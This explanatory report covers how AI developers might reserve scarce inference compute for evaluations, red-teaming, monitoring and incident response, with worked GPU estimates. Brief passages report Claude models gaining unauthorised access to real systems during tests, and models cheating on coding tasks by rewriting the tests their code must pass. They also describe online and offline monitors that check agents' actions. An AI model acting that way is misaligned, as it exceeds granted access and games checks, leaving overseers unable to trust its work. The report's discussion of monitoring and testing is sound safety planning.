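# Reserving scarce inference compute for safety-critical work at AI developers

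## Why safety work competes with customers for the same chips

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do nearly all their work on specialised chips, kept by the tens of thousands in data centres. Training a model takes weeks or months of passing huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its numerical weights after every step. Inference means running the model once its weights are fixed, for example to answer a customer's question or write code. The chip time this uses is called inference compute and is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

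Much of the work that keeps a model from doing harm also requires inference. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do by running it on a long list of tasks, often many times. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault, and every attempt requires another run. Monitoring often uses one model to read the inputs, reasoning or actions of another. After an incident, investigators may need models to search through weeks of logs. These jobs are safety-critical because delaying or skipping them raises the chance that a model causes serious harm or that nobody notices the harm.

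Safety work uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers or capability research, the training and experiments meant to make models more capable. A developer that wants its safety work to continue when demand is high can reserve compute for it. A reservation is a rule that guarantees a workload a stated amount of capacity within a stated time, regardless of other demand. It is worthwhile only if chips are scarce and these uses share the same supply.

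### What can move between uses, and what cannot

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its IPO prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that the company has built its own coordination layer to spread jobs across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

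That is unusually flexible, but there are still limits. Software tuned for a TPU does not run unchanged on an Nvidia chip, so engineers who have only ever deployed a monitor on one family of chips cannot move it to another in an emergency. Location also matters, though more for training than for inference. A large training run needs thousands of chips wired tightly together, but a single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips is enough to serve a model with a trillion weights, according to the calculations behind *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) from the research institute Epoch AI. Safety inference can therefore use scattered spare chips that would be unsuitable for a large training run.

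Contracts set a stricter limit on which chips a developer can redirect. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and sells access to them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this may add around 25 percent to OpenAI's compute, and at most 50 percent, but OpenAI has no operational control over those machines, so it could not take them over for an urgent investigation.

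Because the chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing speed. This unit is useful but can mislead because it ignores memory speed. According to specifications listed by Epoch AI, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has 1.5 times the rated speed of a GB200 rack on 4-bit arithmetic, but both fetch data from memory at the same rate. A model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the speed of that stage depends mainly on memory, so the two racks may generate text at about the same pace. Anyone who states a reservation in H100-equivalents should therefore also name the chips.

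A few evaluation jobs can sometimes share customer machines without noticeably slowing them, but on a busy rack they delay other requests. A rack handles many requests together in a batch, and much of the time is spent fetching the model's weights, which takes as long for one request as for several hundred. In Epoch AI's idealised model of one GB200 rack, a batch of *B* requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, takes whichever is longer of 869 + 0.5*B* and 1.5*B* milliseconds. Going from 400 requests to 800 therefore adds only 19 percent to the batch time, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles it. Batch time starts to rise in proportion to the number of requests at about 870 requests. That threshold falls to about 130 when each request carries 25,000 tokens, and the AI agent transcripts that a monitor has to read can be longer than that.

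### How short the supply is

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) dates the public S-1 to 26 October 2026 and reports revenue of 16.29 billion dollars for the first half of the year, against 8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure costs. Tom's Hardware breaks down the compute bill in the rows below, of which the first two come from the company's accounts and the other two are the outlet's own estimates.

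| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Billion dollars | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | 100% |
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.64 | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 5.93 | 66% |

The table has no separate row for safety work. Evaluations presumably fall under the last row, while monitors that check customer traffic may count as a cost of serving. Customers, including free users, took only about a third of Anthropic's chips.

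Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than its chips could meet, according to the amended filing of 2 November quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A company selling shares has an incentive to advertise demand it cannot meet, so this statement alone should not carry much weight. Anthropic's spending is better evidence, because a company with spare chips would not pay a premium for short-term compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments in the third quarter, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year terms.

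Global capacity is less clear. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second existing chips could produce. Its researchers assumed that every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, was running Kimi K2.6, a strong open model. They calculated the time needed to read a request and write the answer, then adjusted their calculations using 111 real test runs of a related model. They estimated that these chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones, and only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, the kind that long coding sessions produce.

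Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch's researchers assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as engineers reportedly do at Apple and Meta, which gives between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. At the top of that range, with long requests, demand would be eight times supply. With short requests, supply would be ample. The institute is more worried about the growth rates. Supply grows about 3.4-fold a year and the available proxies for demand about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples every year. Nobody outside the companies knows which sizes of model those tokens come from, and smaller, cheaper models may absorb much of the growth. The estimate is too rough to show much more than the direction of the trend.

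Rental prices also suggest that compute is scarce. Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 percent over the first months of 2026. Its researchers also noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year for Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre. That comes to at most about 5.70 dollars per H100-equivalent per hour, and less if the second site's chips are included.

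The chip shortage may not last. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, which would leave the company struggling to pay for the capacity it has ordered. Safety teams would then find idle chips easily, so a reservation would take little capacity from customers and make little difference until demand surged again.

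### What money can buy, and how fast

Anthropic held 131.8 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but it was still short of chips. The company links its first-half results to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and the contracts that Tom's Hardware lists have similar or longer delays. The first AMD chips arrive in 2027, and one large block of TPUs arrives between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic also warns investors of possible problems with building data centers, connecting power and obtaining chips. Even contracted capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if a supplier's own financing fails, according to the amended filing quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

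Developers can sometimes buy compute quickly, but only if somebody else has already built it and is willing to part with it. Short-term compute cost Anthropic 5.0 billion dollars in the third quarter, about half of its 9.9 billion dollar compute bill. SpaceX's AI business owned the Colossus chips and had them running before it rented them out. Anthropic signed its agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026 and expects full delivery only in December. From early 2027, either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

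A rich developer can relieve part of a shortage by buying more chips over a quarter or two, but an incident team needs them immediately. For the first hours and days the stock is fixed, so every extra GPU-hour for the investigation has to come from some other job. Even when new chips arrive, they don't automatically go to the safety teams, because customers and researchers are already waiting for them.

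### Who divides the chips

Outsiders know little about how developers settle these claims. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. OpenAI's figures in Epoch AI's account are totals that don't show how the company divides its compute internally. It had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and its compute spending in 2026 is 50 billion dollars, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman.

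There is also limited evidence of how the larger technology companies divide their compute. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest goes to DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and to internal uses such as recommending content. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then promised "industry-leading levels of compute" to a new laboratory he was recruiting for. It seems that the chief executive can change the division within months, so a safety team has reason to worry about any allocation that depends on goodwill.

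Large computing operations usually allocate capacity in three stages. Executives contract for it a year or more ahead, and managers divide it among departments for several months at a time. Software called a scheduler then assigns chips to individual jobs, minute by minute. A safety team with no share of the managers' budget will have no claim on chips at this last stage either. Developers can also reduce demand directly, as Anthropic has done by cutting customers' quotas at peak hours.

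### An example developer

This example uses a hypothetical company, and all its figures are illustrative. The company has 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 6% of the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| Example developer (illustrative) | H100-equivalents | GPU-hours a day | Cost a day at 2.50 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 45,000 | 1,080,000 | 2.70 million dollars |
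| Capability research | 50,000 | 1,200,000 | 3.00 million dollars |
| All safety work | 5,000 | 120,000 | 0.30 million dollars |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,400,000 | 6.00 million dollars |

The price of 2.50 dollars a GPU-hour is also an assumption, based on a rough estimate of OpenAI's costs. OpenAI reportedly spent 16 billion dollars on cloud compute in 2025, while its stock of chips grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That works out at 1.70 to 2.05 dollars an hour, depending on when in the year the growth happened, and a 30 percent rise brings it to roughly 2.25 to 2.65 dollars. The assumed price is what the developer pays for the hour, not what a customer would pay for the output.

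### Reservation, priority and compute share

Suppose the example developer announces that safety work will get 5 percent of its compute this year, or 43.8 million GPU-hours. This is a compute share, a fraction of the total over a stated period, and OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was a promise of this sort. The company could keep its promise by providing 20,000 chips from October to December and none before then. An incident team that needed chips in March would have none.

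A safety job with top priority in the queue gets the next chips that become free. But if all 100,000 chips are busy with three-day jobs, and the rules do not allow preemption (stopping a lower-priority job to free its chips), the safety job waits for up to three days. Priority also becomes less useful as more teams get it. If the engineers who keep the service running for customers hold the same top rank, the incident team again competes with customers for chips.

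A reservation commits the developer to supplying a set amount of compute by a deadline, such as 2,000 H100-equivalents within 30 minutes of a request, at any hour of the year. The incident team can plan around that commitment, and an auditor can test it by requesting the chips and timing the response. The developer may need priority and preemption to meet the commitment, and the chips may count towards the 5 percent share for safety work. Neither that share nor priority in the queue would by itself guarantee the team 2,000 chips in an emergency.

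## Deciding which workloads count as safety-critical

A developer has to decide which jobs may claim reserved chips before it can guarantee anyone 2,000 of them within 30 minutes. It can't decide this from its compute accounts alone, because they usually sort work by purpose, not urgency. For example, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 6 percent of its AI research compute went to safety work. That category includes evaluation tests, alignment research (getting models to act as people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The 6 percent would cover both an evaluation due on Friday and a study that will run until spring.

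*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes categories for public accounts of compute use. Misuse monitors get their own category, but evaluations fall under internal inference, along with the company's coding agents. A developer that wants to reserve capacity for safety-critical work therefore needs its own inventory of those workloads and their deadlines.

### An inventory of six workloads

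The entries below are judgements about a typical developer. A real inventory would name the company's own jobs, models and dates.

| Workload | What it runs | When, and how predictably | Can it pause? | Model and hardware | If it waits a day | If it waits a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluations | The new model on long lists of tasks, with repeated attempts | Last weeks before a release; predictable unless the final version arrives late | Yes, between tasks; a long agent task may have to start again | The exact version due for release, on chips with enough memory for it | The release slips a day, or testers drop some tasks | The release slips a month, or the model goes out half tested |
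| Red-teaming | Attacks by people or by other models, and the target's replies | Planned campaigns before release; short notice when a new attack appears | Automated attacks can; human testers lose working time | The target model with its filters on, plus any attacking models | Usually little | Attackers may find the fault first |
| Live monitoring | A model that reads requests, replies or agents' actions | Around the clock, in proportion to traffic; fairly predictable | Only if the traffic stops too | Often a small, fast model close to the machines it checks | A day of traffic goes unchecked, or the service stops | Misuse may go unnoticed for weeks |
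| Incident response | Models that search logs, reproduce the fault and test the repair | At once; unpredictable | Not while harm continues; later searches can | The version involved in the incident, plus a strong model to read logs | Harm may continue and evidence may disappear | The same fault may cause more incidents |
| Safety research | Experiments on models' behaviour and inner workings, including small training runs | All year; researchers can plan by the quarter | Yes, if they save their progress | Often small models; sometimes the newest, with access to its weights | Almost nothing | A method may come too late for the next model |
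| Outside testing | Evaluations and attacks by people from other organisations | Usually in a period fixed beforehand; predictable | Poorly, if testers have access for only a few days | The version due for release, sometimes without safeguards, on an isolated network | Testers lose part of their time | The developer may release the model without their findings |

A late evaluation does no harm to the public if the developer holds the release until the results are in. The danger is that managers will keep the launch date and shorten the tests. A company that postpones launches when evaluations run late needs less reserved capacity for them than one that treats launch dates as fixed. The deadline for evaluations may also come well before the launch, because developers often use a new model internally first.

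The inventory should list individual jobs rather than teams, because one team's jobs can have very different deadlines. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an online monitor at Anthropic checks every action of the company's research and engineering agents before it goes ahead, usually within seconds. A separate offline monitor reads records of the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 of them for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a human. If the online monitor runs out of chips, the agents must either stop or act unchecked. The offline monitor could probably fall a few hours behind without much danger, but not a month, because it is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually.

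Some jobs also need a secure network, not just free chips. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured environment at an outside tester let them reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer that moves such a test onto whatever machines are idle risks repeating the accident, so the reservation has to include a network that engineers have already isolated and checked. Anthropic also had to investigate the incidents. Testing and incident response can need chips in the same week, so it would be unwise to count on moving capacity between them.

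Outside testing may become less tied to launch dates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If those evaluators run their own tests, some outside testing will continue all year.

### A test for entry

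Anyone who wants reserved chips for a job should have to name:

1. the decision that depends on the job, and who will make it;
2. the deadline for that decision;
3. the serious harm that could happen, or go unnoticed, if the job is late.

At the example developer, a request that passes might read: "On Friday at noon the release board decides whether to publish the new model. Without the results of the hacking evaluation, it could approve a model that helps criminals break into hospitals." The board can confirm every part of that. A request that contains only "this will improve our understanding of deception in models" may be for work that matters more in the long run, but it doesn't include a decision or a date.

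The job must also be likely to miss its deadline in the ordinary queue, since otherwise it doesn't need the reservation. The person making the decision that depends on the job should confirm the deadline, because the person running the job has a reason to claim an earlier one. For live monitoring, where a decision must be made every few seconds, one approval can cover the whole service, with a new review whenever its purpose changes.

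A workload's right to reserved chips should end once the decision it informs has been made. For example, if the release board makes its decision on Friday, the hacking evaluation should return to the ordinary queue that afternoon, even if the researchers want to run it again.

### Four hard cases

An evaluation can count as safety-critical even if its results go back into training. Suppose engineers test a model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, then use its failures as training examples. The run before the release decision qualifies because the board needs the result, however it is used later. If the engineers then repeat the test every night to choose between training settings, the nightly runs don't qualify. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, companies would record whether each inference job feeds into training. Reviewers could use that record to identify later runs to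 question, but it would not disqualify the first run.

**A misuse filter that also protects revenue.** A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons counts as safety-critical even though it also protects the company from scandal and from losing customers. Its result determines whether a reply goes through, that result is needed before the user sees the reply, and the potential harm is clear. But if the same software also looks for stolen credit cards, that part protects only the company's income and should run on ordinary capacity.

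I am less sure that the filter should draw on the same reserve as the incident team. The filter needs more chips whenever customer traffic grows, so it could gradually use up the whole reserve. I think the customer business should instead supply the filter's chips as part of the cost of serving, under a rule that no traffic goes out unfiltered. A shortage would then reduce sales, which would give managers a reason to buy enough capacity. The lost sales would also give them a reason to weaken the filter on a busy day, so somebody outside the customer business should control the filter's settings.

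Most long-running alignment research does not qualify as safety-critical, because researchers can save their work and resume the next day. This holds even if alignment is the most important problem, since a reservation protects work against short delays, and the risk to research is repeated delays that add up over a year. Guaranteeing research a minimum share of compute each quarter addresses that risk better. Some projects may need something other than more compute. Anthropic notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A research job can still qualify temporarily if the release board needs its result by a set date, for example to learn whether a new method finds hidden goals in a model it is about to approve.

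Suppose a bank that is a large customer reports that somebody has stolen its access key and is sending requests to the model. If the thief is using the model to attack other companies, investigators have to decide within hours which accounts to shut down, and their work counts as safety-critical. If the thief has only run up a bill, the developer can cancel the key in minutes and work out the refund on ordinary capacity. Investigators may not know at first which case they are dealing with, so they could get reserved chips for a few hours and then have to justify keeping them. The amount the bank spends should not affect the decision, and a report from a student with a free account should get the same treatment. An approver from outside the sales department would make this easier to enforce.

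### Work that serves both safety and capability

Much safety work also makes models more useful. Two rules for counting such work in public accounts of how a company uses its compute appeared in the autumn of 2026. Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic counts compute as capability work if it advances safety and capability equally, so it calls its safety figures conservative. Dean and Larsen would count compute as capability work if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety.

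At the example developer (all figures are illustrative), researchers run a model on thousands of programming tasks to find cases where it cheats, for example by rewriting the test that its code should pass. They then train it on corrected examples. Everyone agrees that the main benefit is a more honest model, but the model also writes somewhat better code. The job uses 500 H100-equivalents, or 12,000 GPU-hours a day, which is a tenth of the company's safety compute.

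| The cheating job (illustrative) | Anthropic's rule | Dean and Larsen's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a safety gain, some capability gain | Safety, presumably | Capability |
| Equal gains | Capability | Capability |
| Company's safety share with the job as described | 5.0% | 4.5% |

Work that leans towards safety presumably counts in full, but Anthropic's rule, as Reuters reports it, covers only work that serves safety and capabilities equally. If so, the company's total includes the capability gains that come with safety-leaning work, and is less conservative than it looks.

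Under Anthropic's rule, staff have an incentive to argue that a project leans slightly towards safety. They will often be able to, because there is no common unit for comparing a more honest model with one that writes better code. A team could rewrite its project description, or add a small safety experiment to a large training run, to get the whole job classified as safety work.

Dean and Larsen's rule makes that argument harder to make, since a team would have to show that its work doesn't help capability at all. The rule encourages staff to keep safety work well away from training, which makes the accounts easier to check but may also discourage some of the most useful projects. The cheating job is one example, because finding the fault does little for users until somebody trains it out. Staff might also report the search for cheating as safety work and pass the results to the training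 team informally.

Taken literally, the rule could also exclude nearly all safety research, since almost anything people learn about a model's faults may help someone improve it. Dean and Larsen are less strict in their detailed categories, which leave research with "minimal" capability effects out of the capability total. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but say the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute to greatly advance capability.

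Both rules err towards over-counting capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) explicitly defend that choice. They want a definition for limiting the compute used in capability research that still works when companies relabel their projects. For that purpose, wrongly exempting a capability project is worse than wrongly counting a safety project as capability work.

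Misclassifying a job has different consequences for a reservation. If the example developer kept every dual-purpose job out of the reserved class, it would exclude the hacking evaluation as soon as engineers planned to learn from the results, and the board might then approve the model without seeing those results. So a company should decide separately whether a job may use the reserved chips and how to count it in the accounts. The evaluation can run on reserved chips because the board needs the results for its Friday meeting, and still count as capability work in the published figures.

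The accounting also affects how early a company can safely commit to a fixed share of compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Among the fixed shares that Gan tested, committing compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm, unless that research also advances capability. The result comes from simulations, not company records, but it is a reason to identify dual-purpose work before fixing a share for several years.

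### How a priority class fills up

If the example developer defines "safety-critical" broadly, research projects might occupy 1,500 of its 2,000 reserved chips. If an incident team then needs 12,000 GPU-hours to search its logs, the search would take 24 hours on the remaining 500 chips instead of 6 hours on all 2,000, unless the rules allow preemption within the reserved class. This delay could happen even though the reservation is still formally in place and everyone was honest about the research being useful for safety.

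Every team has an incentive to label its jobs safety-critical, because labeled jobs get chips sooner and the delay falls on somebody else. The incentive is strongest when the ordinary queue is long, which is also when the reservation matters most. If the safety-critical class gets crowded, managers can create a higher one, but that will get crowded too if the entry rules stay loose.

Companies could also deliberately abuse a reserved pool. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could evade almost any limit on AI development by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. If nobody may question how a reserved pool is used because it is meant for safety work, a company could easily hide prohibited work there.

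Strict review can delay an incident team that can't wait for a committee. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on research, but a log search of 50 GPU-hours could be the most urgent job of the year. The developer could admit small jobs at once and review them the next day, with a daily limit for each team to prevent anyone from splitting a large project into small jobs. Incident jobs of any size could start with the duty officer's approval, and the officer would have to record the decision, deadline and harm within a few hours.

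Approvers can also check the reserved class when no release is pending and no incident is open. If live monitoring has its own chips, the class should then contain almost no urgent work. If it is full, the approvers should go through the jobs one at a time and ask again which decision each is for.

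## Estimating the capacity that evaluations and red-teaming need

A hacking evaluation in the reserved class needs enough chips to finish before the release board meets. How many it needs depends on the number of attempts, the tokens each attempt uses and the time left. Attempts have become much longer, and testers have found that cutting them short can hide what a model is able to do.

### Why testing takes more compute than it used to

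A model can answer an exam question in one reply, but an agent (a model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a command line) may run for hours and rereads much of its growing transcript at every step. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens in one pass through MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions for agents.

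The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, has measured how token use grows with task length. Its paper *More compute, more capability* uses the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Token use grew roughly as human working time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise faster than the fitted curve, so they are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

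Test suites are also adding longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures how well agents handle long tasks, raised from 14 to 31 the number of tasks in its suite that take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

Capacity estimates also have to include repeat runs, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On τ-bench, a benchmark (standard set of tasks) that includes airline customer service, success can drop from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent must succeed on all eight runs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about 40,000 dollars on 21,730 attempts across 9 models and 9 benchmarks. That paid for one run of each combination, and Hugging Face puts the cost of eight runs at about 320,000 dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly 800 dollars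 for a single agent on eight benchmarks.

Researchers have found ways to shrink ordinary question sets, in one case from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. Agent tests are much harder to shrink. Using only tasks of medium difficulty cuts their number by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while keeping the ranking of agents the same, but a ranking isn't enough for a release board, which needs to know what one particular model can do.

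### How the token budget changes the result

Testers usually limit the tokens an agent may use on each attempt. The clearest evidence that this limit matters comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI now estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. No model finished the attack on less than 30 million tokens, so a test limited to 10 million would have shown every model failing to finish.

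AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a similar pattern on shorter hacking tasks. For about 8 percent of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, which is a little over 5 points for each of the 4.6 doublings.

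The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could do the same on tasks that take about 14 hours. The trend in task length over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A limit that was more than enough for last year's model may be too low for a newer one.

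Not every test responds this way. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow, with five attempts per task in each of two set-ups.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
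| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two coding tests gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. In one set-up, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was right, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points. That feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, but less realistic for someone asking a model how to make a pathogen. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, likewise expects extra inference to help most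 on tasks with checkable answers and tasks that take people a long time.

### What recent evaluations used

The largest budgets are now in the billions of tokens. In MirrorCode, a test Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. One run lasted 19 days and cost 2,600 dollars, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved mathematical problems and highlight only one score, 3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cost of The Last Ones comes from an AISI paper summarised in Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), and METR's timings come from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

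| Test | Attempts per model | Limit per attempt | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, shorter hacking tasks | Several per task | 50 million tokens | About 10 dollars an attempt, at most 60 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | 10 for the newest models | 100 million tokens | About 80 dollars and 10 hours for the best Opus 4.6 run |
| METR, time horizons | 6 per task, about 1,000 in all | A token and a time limit | 1 to 2 weeks in all |
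| Epoch AI, MirrorCode | 3 for each of 30 tasks | 10 billion tokens and 7 days | Up to 900 billion tokens in all |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, unsolved problems | 1 per problem | 300 dollars and 72 hours | At most 20,400 dollars |

The totals for MirrorCode and the unsolved problems are upper limits, since many attempts end early. These sums are small for a company that spends billions on compute, and the difficulty for a developer is getting the chips in the week it needs them.

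### From tokens to GPUs

The number of chips an evaluation needs is the work divided by what one chip can do before the deadline:

GPUs = (tokens × rerun factor) ÷ (tokens per GPU-second × 3,600 × utilisation × hours available)

The rerun factor allows for attempts that testers have to repeat because a machine crashed or a task turned out to be broken. If a third of all attempts fail this way, including the repeats, the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 1.5. A third is not especially pessimistic, since about 40 percent of runs on two of the benchmarks in Kapoor and colleagues' project hit errors in the test environment. Utilisation is the share of time the chips run at full speed. The chips often sit partly idle while an agent waits for a program to finish.

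The example developer (all figures are illustrative) plans 40 test suites of 500 tasks, with 10 attempts per task and 1 million tokens per attempt. That makes 200 billion tokens, or 300 billion with a rerun factor of 1.5. At 2,000 tokens per GPU-second and 60 percent utilisation, one GPU processes 4.32 million tokens an hour. The evaluation therefore takes about 69,400 GPU-hours and costs about 174,000 dollars.

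| Time available for running the tests (illustrative) | GPUs needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 8 |
| 30 days | 96 |
| 10 days | 289 |
| 3 days | 965 |
| 1 day | 2,894 |

The work is the same in every row, and it amounts to 0.16 percent of the GPU-hours that the company gives to safety in a year. The number of chips the testers need depends far more on the deadline than on the total amount of work. Eight chips would be enough if the testers could spread the evaluation over the year, but the version due for release exists only in the last few weeks before release.

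Developers also can't spend all of the time available for an evaluation running tests. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to connect the new model and find the tools that bring out its abilities. Machines break and tasks need repairs. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check whether it had enough tokens. If the example developer has ten days but spends three on preparation and four on review, it needs 965 GPUs to finish the runs in the remaining three days, instead of 289 over the full ten.

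Beyond a certain point, extra chips don't make testing finish sooner, because each attempt has to go through its steps in order, even if testers run a thousand attempts in parallel. A ten-hour attempt at The Last Ones can finish within three days, but a MirrorCode attempt that uses its full seven days cannot, however many GPUs the company has free.

A larger token budget also increases the number of GPUs needed. If the company gives the hardest 5 percent of its tasks 50 million tokens per attempt and leaves the rest at 1 million, the total rises to 690 billion tokens. Processing them takes 998 GPUs over ten days, but 3,328 over three, which exceeds the 2,000 the company has reserved. Managers can plan for a larger budget months ahead, but they get almost no warning when a final version arrives a week late and shortens the testing period.

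The least certain number in the example is the 2,000 tokens per GPU-second. Kobrosly, on a personal website, estimates about 1,987 output tokens a second for an H100 running a model with 70 billion weights at 60 percent utilisation. The largest models have many times more weights and are slower, but the machine has already processed and stored much of the text an agent reads, and reusing it takes little compute.

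Prices offer a rough check on the example's assumptions, which come to 58 cents per million tokens before reruns. Crosley notes in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that AISI reported about 85 dollars for a run of 100 million tokens on one of Anthropic's Opus models, or 85 cents per million. That price presumably includes a profit for the seller, so the example's figure looks plausible. But if the real speed were 500 tokens per GPU-second, the ten-day requirement would be 1,157 GPUs. Before deciding how much to reserve, the developer should run perhaps 1 percent of the attempts on its own machines and measure the GPU-hours.

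The estimate also needs to include work that the token count leaves out. Many tests use a second model to grade the answers. In PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research, grading costs about $1,320 on top of $8,000 for the attempts. Other tests, such as METR's RE-Bench, have the agent train models, so one pass through RE-Bench takes between 56 and 336 H100-hours, whatever the token budget.

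### Where testers can save compute

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. Running every test on every checkpoint is wasteful, and for small models it can use more compute than training did. The example developer could run only the 4 of its 40 suites that are closest to a danger threshold, with 3 attempts per task on each checkpoint. That takes 6 billion tokens, or about 29 GPUs for three days. It would then run the full set on the release version. It would have to start very long tests on an earlier checkpoint, then repeat them in a shorter form at the end to see whether the results have changed.

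Stopping early can save more. AISI has published a free tool for this, described in its *Optimal stopping*. After each batch of results, the tool estimates the range in which the model's true score probably lies, and it stops sampling once that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool on evaluations with 200 tasks and 10 repeats. It cut the planned attempts by 57 to 97 percent without changing the overall conclusions.

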